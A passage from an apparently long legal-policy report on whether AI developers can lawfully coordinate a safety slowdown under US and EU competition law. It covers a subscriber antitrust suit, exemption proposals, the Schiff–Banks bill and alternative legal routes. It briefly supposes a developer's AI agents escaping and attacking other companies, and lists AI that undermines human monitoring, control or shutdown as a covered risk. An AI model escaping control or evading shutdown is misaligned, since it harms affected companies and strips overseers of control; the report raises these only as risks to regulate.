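| Joint condition for restarting | Nobody gets a head start | It shows that they set the timing of products together |

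Developers can lower the legal risk of an agreed pause by making its terms vaguer, but then each has less reason to trust the others. Precise terms, such as a written trigger and an end date, could also help the defense a little, because they are evidence that the companies were trying to prevent a specific harm. But under the per se rule, a court wouldn't consider that purpose.

A developer might try to avoid making an agreement with its rivals by announcing publicly that it will stop if they do. Anthropic has said something close to this. Courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely because they watch and respond to one another, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. But public statements can count as offers. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film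 distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The Court inferred a conspiracy from the distributors' largely matching response, without evidence that they had discussed it with one another.

A separate law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used a public call with investors to signal that it would end a price war if its main rival did the same. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that law, and a call for safety is easier to defend than a call for higher prices, but the FTC can still act against a proposal made in public.

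### Joint requests to government

Companies can lawfully ask the government to impose a restriction that would be illegal for them to agree on privately. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after Supreme Court decisions from 1961 and 1965, competitors generally aren't liable under antitrust law for jointly petitioning the government, even if they aim to hurt other competitors. In the first case, railroads had campaigned for laws that would burden truckers. The main exception is for sham petitions, in which companies use the process itself to harass a rival and don't care about the outcome.

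The developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause, but they couldn't safely begin one together while Congress considered it. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this boycott was illegal per se, although the lawyers wanted the city to change its rules and argued that better pay would improve the defense of the poor. They were free to ask for higher fees but not to withhold their services together to get them.

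*Allied Tube* also limits the doctrine. The steel companies claimed the doctrine's protection because governments often adopted the electrical code as law. The Court rejected that claim, since the association that publishes the code is private. SAFA would be in the same position even if Congress later copied its standards.

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and they argued that federal officials had known of the program. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval would have given the companies no immunity. The White House encouraged the AI developers' talks on standards and their regular meetings under its accord, without changing the antitrust laws. The developers can meet and write standards,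 but a White House invitation wouldn't protect them if they also agreed on how fast to develop AI.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

A current case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, may test how much of this applies to AI. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that four users from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They hope to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. The case is in the federal court for the Northern District of California and makes a single claim under Section 1.

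The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and his rivals' same-day replies as the acceptance. They quote the essay's call for "industry-wide coordination" and its claim that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They also cite Altman's statement two days later that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

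They also allege private contacts. Their evidence includes the July staff statement, the working group on standards and OpenAI's public confirmation of that work.

This evidence varies in strength. The staff statement asked for government support, so the petitioning doctrine probably prevents the plaintiffs from treating it as a violation in itself. A judge could still admit it as evidence of what the companies wanted. The working group shows that rivals met, but by most accounts they discussed standards and testing. Musk's three-word reply promised nothing, and SpaceXAI wasn't one of the three companies in the group, so the case against that company looks weaker. OpenAI can keep Altman's promise to admit evaluators without slowing down, and none of the public replies set a pace, a start date or a way to check compliance.

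The companies' later conduct doesn't clearly help the plaintiffs. Anthropic delayed its next model, while Google released several. In two other recent cases, judges refused to dismiss conspiracy claims based on the companies' alleged conduct. A judge in Illinois found it plausible that cardboard makers had coordinated six price increases, partly because their public announcements came so close together (A&O Shearman, *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action*, 2026). In November a judge in the same California district let consumers sue three memory-chip makers over alleged supply cuts, which she compared to "hawks flying in formation" (The Vanguard USA, *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*, 2026). The AI subscribers can cite more explicit statements than those plaintiffs could, but much less matching conduct.

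The plaintiffs also have to show a loss. They claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that customers pay the same monthly price for a model that has improved less than it would have under competition. They concede that the effect hasn't yet appeared in products, because the alleged agreement dates only from September, but say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives.

That will be hard to prove. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options. The AI subscribers don't need such evidence to begin their case, but to win damages they will have to show what models they would have had without the alleged agreement.

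The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But they call Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

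The plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is a fair statement of the Supreme Court's rule in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Their case is weaker on whether the companies decided anything together.

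The case was still at an early stage in December. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and to invoke arbitration, which the users opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November a judge refused to separate it from them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court doesn't appear to have certified a class or ruled on whether the public statements could amount to an agreement. As of early October, it had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

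### Treble damages and who can sue

A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit for damages receives three times the proven loss, plus legal fees. Suppose 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year because of an illegal slowdown. Their total loss would be $120 million, and the award would be $360 million. Each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, and under a 1981 Supreme Court decision, a company that pays can't make the others contribute. If one of four defendants settled early for $30 million, the other three would still face $330 million, because courts subtract settlements after trebling. This gives each defendant a reason to settle before the others, even if it thinks it would probably win.

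These amounts are invented, and they are small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A larger or longer slowdown would cost more, and business customers could sue as well. A lawsuit also forces a company to hand over internal messages, which may deter a developer with valuable secrets more than the damages would. The Justice Department can also prosecute clear per se violations as crimes, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison.

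Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits. A Justice Department letter approving a joint project wouldn't stop them, though it might make a judge more sympathetic to the companies. State attorneys general can also sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws, and Felstead stresses that they don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Twelve state attorneys general challenged Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department declined to, and in September 2026 they reached a settlement that imposed conditions on the deal.

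Antitrust law doesn't give everyone with an interest in safety a claim. After the carmakers' decree, farmers sued over crops they said smog had damaged. A federal appeals court in California held in 1973 that they had no right to antitrust damages, because their losses fell outside the part of the economy where the alleged conspiracy had restrained competition. If AI developers jointly held back a safeguard, the victims of a resulting disaster could face the same obstacle and would then have to rely mainly on other kinds of law. Subscribers who think a pause has made their product worse are much closer to the plaintiffs antitrust law is meant to protect.

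Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages. Developers that began a pause in December 2026 with the administration's approval could therefore still face new claims in late 2030, nearly two years into the next president's term.

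## The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Congress, unlike an administration, can protect developers from antitrust suits brought by a later administration or by their own subscribers. It can do this by passing an exemption, a statute that takes defined conduct outside antitrust law. Farm cooperatives and insurers have long had partial exemptions. The press and some companies call the proposed exemption for AI a waiver, which makes it sound like something an official could grant.

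The dispute became public on 12 September, when Amodei wrote in an essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). Others have described the request more broadly. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The New Indian Express describes one that would let them agree on such limits. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

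AI developers can already legally discuss most safety matters with each other, but an agreement to slow development would probably be illegal. Some people who seem to disagree about an exemption therefore have different kinds of cooperation in mind.

### Why some want a statute

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that uncertainty about the law stops useful work even when it is probably legal. Suppose a researcher at developer A finds a trick that makes A's model give instructions for a pathogen, and suspects that B's model has the same flaw. Warning B would almost certainly be lawful, but that depends on the facts, so A's lawyers need time to check, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask them. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find this even harder.

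The article's proposal would also protect agreements that are much less likely to be legal under current law, such as a joint limit on who can use new models. If developer A restricts a model to trusted partners to stop Chinese companies from distilling it, but developer B sells a similar model to everyone, the Chinese companies can distill B's. The restriction works only if both adopt it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking skills in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, so a delay of a few months would be a large part of the lead.

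Another example is early access for the government. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit new models for review up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. Several developers might prefer to give the government 90 days but fear losing customers if they do so alone. They could all agree to wait, but that would be an agreement about release dates.

### Why others think existing law is enough

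Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said he saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety. OpenAI had already joined those talks, so he was unlikely to call them illegal. His remark leaves open whether the companies would need a waiver to agree on a slower pace. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, and Stanley Woodward, a senior official in the department under Trump, also consider existing law sufficient.

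Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. Some distrusted exemptions in general. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Others doubted that Congress could write a sensible rule for a technology that changes so quickly, and noted that an agency can amend or withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

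Not all the answers support leaving the law as it is. One expert conceded that the lack of an exemption might deter useful cooperation but still thought a standards organization could work within current law. Another opposed an exemption, arguing that developers had shown they lack the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of opinion.

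One respondent pointed out a weakness in the position that existing law can distinguish real safety work from harmful restraints. To allow an agreement because its safety benefits outweigh its harm to competition, judges would have to do the kind of weighing that the Supreme Court seemed to rule out in the engineers' case. This is a problem mainly for a coordinated delay. A joint test hardly restricts competition, so it can pass the rule of reason without that weighing.

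### Would an exemption protect incumbents?

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected a few days after Amodei's essay. He said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also fears that an exemption would help the leading companies. Koenig reports that the administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging".

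Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that the rules for AI can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

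An exemption alone would be a poor way to keep out challengers. If the three leading developers stopped for three months, Cohere and the others could use the time to catch up. Combining the exemption with rules for all developers would create the barrier, which is why Ferguson objected to the two requests together. The three companies could use protected meetings to settle on a standard that suits them and then ask Congress to impose it. They could also agree on restrictions that hurt outsiders directly, such as limits on who may build products with their models.

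The risk that an antitrust exemption would give incumbents too much power depends on what it covers. Exempting warnings about dangerous flaws would give them little power over anyone, especially if small developers could receive the warnings too, but exempting agreements on model release and access would give them much more.

### Does legal fear stop cooperation?

Supporters of a statute need to show that developers would cooperate more if the law were clearer. The companies have said for years that antitrust concerns hinder cooperation, and Just Security adds that employees often say the same in off-the-record meetings. The head of the Frontier Model Forum made a similar point to Congress about distillation. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that, without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees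 of rival developers.

Most of this evidence comes from interested parties. Developers would gain legal protection from an exemption, and the Forum represents developers. The Just Security article discloses that its authors had drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, the main proposal for an AI exemption. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. The interested parties' claims may still be true, and company lawyers would know whether antitrust law deters cooperation. But a company that doesn't want to help a rival also has a reason to blame the law.

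The best evidence from a source with no commercial stake concerns cybersecurity rather than AI. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. AI companies quite plausibly get similar advice.

But the timing of cooperation in AI doesn't fit the theory well. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made the law less clear. Three months later the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. On 18 September 2026 users sued over the alleged slowdown, and 11 days later three of the four defendants and SpaceXAI's parent signed an accord that included regular meetings on standards. The uncertainty didn't stop cooperation, though it might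 have grown faster under clearer law.

Differences between companies also suggest other causes. SpaceXAI isn't a member of the Forum, although it operates under the same antitrust law as the six companies that are. No developer appears to have published a Justice Department letter approving a joint safety test, although seeking one would be an obvious step if legal fear were the main obstacle. The lack of published letters is only weak evidence, since they take a long time to get and the request becomes public.

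Fear of antitrust law probably hinders joint action against distillers and coordinated delay, where the legal risk is substantial. The evidence that it blocks joint testing is much weaker. Developers could provide better evidence by giving Congress, in confidence if necessary, a list of the projects their lawyers stopped and why.

### The legal routes

Developers who want more certainty don't have to wait for an AI exemption. The table compares it with the other routes.

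| Route | What it can cover | How soon it could help | Who has to respect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Any conduct the agencies choose to discuss, in general terms | Months or more | The agencies that issue it, until they withdraw it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Information about cyberattacks and defenses | At once, while it is in force | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs |
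| Business review letter | One proposed project | Often months | The Justice Department, though it can change its mind |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and some production | At once, with a notice due within 90 days | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Joint action that helps national defense | About three months in the pandemic | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs |
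| Legal mandate | Whatever the law requires of each developer | Days for some executive orders, years for many statutes | Every developer it covers, willing or not |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing and coordinated delay for six kinds of risk | Not yet law | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs, if the companies prove their defense |

### Guidance and letters

The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 dated from 2000 and weren't about AI. They included two safety zones, sets of conditions under which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. With six frontier developers, a research project by two of them would leave four others, one more than required. The safety zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se, so they would have given little protection to developers planning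 a joint pause. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comment on replacing the guidelines. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other research groups urged them to address AI security. The agencies don't appear to have issued such guidance by early December.

They could do so quite easily for information sharing, because they did it for cybersecurity in April 2014, when their joint statement said that antitrust law shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Information about an attack, like a warning about a failed safeguard, is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. In September, several experts cited the 2014 statement as a reason to doubt that Amodei needed a waiver. But the statement dealt with sharing information, not with slowing development.

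Companies can get a firmer answer about a single project by requesting a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue. In October 2014 it approved a platform on which companies could share data about cyberattacks. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Just Security complains that both often take months, and a respondent to the Chamber's survey asked for "prompt (!) responses". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, however, the Justice Department promised to answer requests about public health within seven days, and it could make the same promise for AI safety without any new law.

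Neither guidance nor a letter binds private plaintiffs or the states.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress solved that problem for cybersecurity 20 months after the agencies' statement. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies don't violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they share certain information about cyberattacks or help one another against them. The exemption also covers state antitrust law to the extent that that law is consistent with federal law.

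The act already helps AI developers a little. If one developer's agents escaped and attacked other companies, the act would let that developer tell its rivals which network addresses and methods the agents had used. But the act is about threats to information systems, so it wouldn't cover sharing information about a model's ability to help make a pathogen.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also shows that legal protection does not guarantee cooperation. Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participation in the government's automated exchange under the act fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022. Companies had other reasons not to take part, even though the act protected them.

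The act is also temporary. It lapsed for several weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and its latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. As of early December, Congress doesn't appear to have extended it again. If it lapses again, the act would still protect information companies have already shared, but not new exchanges.

### Notifying a joint research project

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gets less attention in this dispute than it deserves. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the parties notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the act also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss. In the earlier example, the companies would then owe $120 million plus interest and legal fees, not $360 million. The limit applies to suits by both states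 and private plaintiffs.

Just Security argues that notification will generally be unavailable for AI security work, because researchers often need to help each other quickly and informally. That objection is strong when someone has just found a dangerous flaw, but weak for a planned joint test, where A and B should have a written agreement anyway to control access to their models. Notification would require them to let the government publish their names and the purpose of the test, which seems reasonable.

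A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. SAFA, the planned AI standards body, might qualify if it adopts such procedures. The protection covers only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it.

The act doesn't cover an agreement to pause. It excludes most restrictions on what the parties may do outside the joint project, and an agreement to stop training or selling their own models is such a restriction.

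### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the least familiar route, but probably the only one that could protect a coordinated delay without a new statute. It lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when there may be a direct threat to national defense. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. Federal officials must attend the meetings, so the companies can't settle matters in private.

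The government has used this section mostly to increase supplies or keep them ready, for example by arranging for commercial ships to carry military cargo. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to set up an agreement that helped companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. The agreement took effect in August, about three months after the first public meeting.

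The section appears never to have been used to hold back a product. The government could argue that delaying a model helps national defense if the model would let novices make biological weapons, but opponents would reply that the statute exists to increase production. The larger obstacle is political, because the President has to want the agreement and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

### A legal mandate

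If a law requires each developer to test or delay its models, the companies don't need to agree on anything. People who fear an exemption and people who want one come closest to agreeing on such a law. In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), which opposes the bill, says it could lead to the nationalization of a model.

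In June, three months before he asked for a waiver, Amodei also called for compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Under his November proposals, the government could block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also wants AI companies to remain liable under existing law for harm they cause carelessly, even if they comply with the new rules (thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An antitrust exemption would fit into this plan as a temporary measure until Congress acts.

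The executive branch can sometimes act much faster than Congress. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and it asked OpenAI to release another only to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The controls lasted 18 days. No developer had to agree with a rival, so antitrust law hardly mattered. But members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, and a technology company sued. This approach also lets one official decide which company has to stop.

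### What the Schiff–Banks bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers the potential for AI to do any of six things:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security (this includes theft and distillation);
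- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

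The bill protects two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information about these risks or give each other "assistance" in dealing with them, which includes software, hardware, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce the risks. In principle, every frontier developer in the United States could agree to stop training, so it is misleading to describe the bill as an information-sharing law.

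Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. Companies planning a large merger, by comparison, usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. The bill would keep the notice confidential, so customers might not learn why a product was late. It also sets no maximum length for a delay.

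### Exclusive purpose and the burden of proof

The main safeguard is that companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose, so the condition is less strict than it sounds. Six developers would probably meet it if they delayed models that had failed a pathogen test, but probably not if they also delayed models that had passed, to keep their release dates aligned.

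A delay might keep its protection even if it saved the companies money or prevented a price war, as long as they didn't agree to it for those reasons. A plaintiff would look for evidence that they did, such as the line about commercial advantage that the subscribers quote from Amodei's essay. But that line more naturally describes a way of making safety affordable.

The companies would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, or show to be more likely than not, both their good faith and their exclusive purpose. The exemption is a defense that they raise after someone sues, so it wouldn't spare them a lawsuit or the duty to hand over internal messages. If 10 million subscribers again lost $1 a month each, a three-month delay would mean $90 million in trebled damages. Companies with an 80% chance of proving their defense, and no other way to win, would still face expected damages of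 $18 million plus legal costs. The exemption would leave them much better off than having no defense, but without the certainty that supporters of a statute want.

Companies that receive information or help would also need reasonable internal controls to keep employees from using it for other purposes. For example, B could share A's test results with its safety team but not with the people who set prices.

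The bill's protection for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but this list doesn't apply to its protection for coordinated delay. A price agreement still wouldn't qualify as a coordinated delay, because it doesn't delay or limit AI. But a boycott might, if developers described it as a limit on deployment, and so might an agreement for one developer to stay out of hospitals and another out of banks. Only the exclusive-purpose test could then exclude such agreements. Congress could apply the whole list to both sharing and delay, and state that a notified delay doesn't itself count as any of the listed practices.

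Just Security argues that the bill's safeguards together make abuse highly unlikely. That seems right for information sharing, but whether it holds for a long delay depends heavily on how willing judges would be to question companies' stated motives.

### Injunctions

The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption wouldn't prevent this if the companies failed to prove their defense or if the attorney general showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

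An administration opposed to slowing down could use the second ground against a sincere safety agreement. Dangerous AI development by China is one of the covered risks, so the attorney general could argue that a three-month pause by American developers would help China build a threatening model first. A court would have to weigh that danger against the danger of releasing the American models, which even experts find difficult.

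The bill doesn't let the attorney general stop a protected delay just because it harms customers too much. If six developers withheld a useful medical model for a year to remove a small risk of misuse, they might meet every condition. Limiting the length of each delay, with renewal allowed after a new notice, would reduce this problem without making short delays harder.

### From an amendment to a stalled bill

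Schiff and Banks first offered their exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record for 13 July 2026 prints the amendment with a note that it was "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, this means an amendment is available for later consideration, not that senators have rejected it. The separate bill, introduced ten days later, differs in several ways.

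| Subject | Amendment, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated delay | Protects exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Also protects the agreement to delay |
| Distillation by a hostile country | Not named in the main list of foreign threats | Named |
| Critical infrastructure | Includes effects on national economic security | Leaves these out |
| AI that improves itself | A "reasonable risk" of another covered harm is enough | Requires a "substantial risk" |
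| Injunctions | No special provision | Lets the attorney general stop a delay that increases risk |

The change to the delay clause matters most. Under the amendment, developers could have discussed a joint delay with some protection, but it was unclear whether they could safely carry one out. The amendment was therefore closer to the waiver for conversations that Amodei later requested, while the bill covers what he would need to coordinate the pace of development.

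The exemption's path through the defense bill is only partly known. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The exemption was apparently no longer in the bill by mid-September. A month later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate hadn't yet voted on its own.

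In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version of the defense bill, with little time left, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a strong push to add limits on chip exports to China. thezvi notes that the three bills Amodei supported by name in his second essay were also about chips. There is no public sign that the antitrust exemption has returned to the defense bill, though negotiators can add provisions late. Like the other AI bills, the proposed exemption will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed it.

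### A joint test and a three-month delay

In the first case below, developers A and B run the pathogen test on each other's unreleased models, exchange scores and decide separately what to do. In the second, the models fail, and all six frontier developers agree not to release any model above the danger threshold for three months.

| Route | Joint pathogen test | Three-month coordinated delay |
|---|---|---|
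| Agency guidance | Would probably reassure most lawyers | Can't stop subscribers or states from suing |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Doesn't cover biology | Doesn't cover it |
| Business review letter | Suits a regular testing program | Could take longer than the delay, and approval is unlikely |
| Cooperative research law | Good fit, with limited damages | Excluded |
| Defense Production Act | Possible, but excessive | Possible in theory, but untested |
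| Legal mandate | Could require each developer to take the test | Strongest legal basis, and covers unwilling developers |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Covered without notice | Covered after notice, if the companies prove their purpose |

A and B don't need to wait for Congress. They can sign an agreement that keeps prices and release dates out of the exchange, notify the agencies under the cooperative research law, and request a business review letter if they plan to repeat the test. The Schiff–Banks bill would help more with informal warnings between researchers, because the existing routes for those are slow or incomplete.

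The six developers have no good way to agree on the delay under existing law. Agency guidance could protect them only from action by the agencies, and a Defense Production Act agreement would need a President who wanted to slow AI down. For firm protection, they need either an antitrust exemption that covers agreements on delay or a law that requires them to stop.

An exemption would also make the pause easier to enforce. American courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so a developer that left an illegal pause early could ignore any penalty in the contract. If the pause were legal, the others could sue for the penalty, and a large enough penalty would remove the incentive to leave. But a contract binds only those who sign it. If one of the six developers refused to sign, the other five could lawfully pause, but the sixth could take their customers. A mandate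 would stop all six.

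## Competition law outside the United States

The Schiff–Banks bill, if passed, would protect six developers that paused together from American antitrust law only. They also sell their models in Europe, Britain and elsewhere, where other competition rules apply. Hua and Belfield (2021), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, explain that European Union (EU) law can reach any foreign company that is active in the EU. A breach can lead to private lawsuits and a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $4 billion, compared with $1.2 billion under the AI Act.

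A 1918 American antitrust exemption lets exporters form cartels for sales abroad. Wood-pulp producers relied on it when the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, accused them of coordinating prices in Europe. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the EU's highest court saw no conflict between the two legal systems, because the American law allowed the cartel but didn't require it. The Schiff–Banks bill would likewise allow a delay but not require one. The developers could leave Europe out of their agreement, but releasing a dangerous model there would defeat the agreement's purpose.

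### Agreements and concerted practices

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, companies have no binding agreement but knowingly substitute "practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition", as the European Court of Justice put it in 1972. A single meeting can amount to a concerted practice if a company learns a rival's plans there and stays in the market.

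Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March the acting head of the European Commission's competition department said officials could pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without showing a formal agreement. The same law would apply to AI developers that signaled a slowdown to one another. But similar behavior alone doesn't prove collusion. In 1993 the European Court of Justice threw out most of the wood-pulp case because the producers' similar prices had other plausible explanations.

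A restriction "by object" is so harmful by nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove its effects. Examples include fixing prices, limiting output and paying a rival to delay a product. Good intentions don't change the classification. In 2008 the court held that a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce excess capacity was a restriction by object, even though they wanted to rescue their industry. A coordinated delay by AI developers would probably get the same treatment, especially since Article 101(1) mentions limits on "technical development".

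### The four conditions for an exemption

Unlike the American per se rule, EU law lets companies try to justify even a restriction by object. Under Article 101(3), they must prove that their agreement meets four conditions, which the table applies to the joint pathogen test and the three-month delay.

| Condition | Joint pathogen test | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress | Likely, if it makes models safer | Possible, but the companies must show how much risk it removes |
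| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Users get safer models | Users wait, and much of the benefit goes to other people |
| It restricts competition no more than necessary | Doubtful if an outside tester could do the work | Doubtful if a limited release would be enough |
| It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market | Developers still compete | A serious problem if all six stop |

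The last condition creates a dilemma for developers. A pause prevents more harm if every developer joins, but each one that joins reduces the remaining competition. Developers could reply that they would still compete with one another through their existing models.

Hua and Belfield think a restriction by object can rarely meet all four conditions in practice. But in at least one encouraging precedent, a decision published in 2000, the Commission let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop making their least energy-efficient models. It counted both buyers' lower electricity bills and the reduction in pollution as benefits. AI users, however, would get no comparable saving from a delay.

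### The Commission's 2023 guidelines

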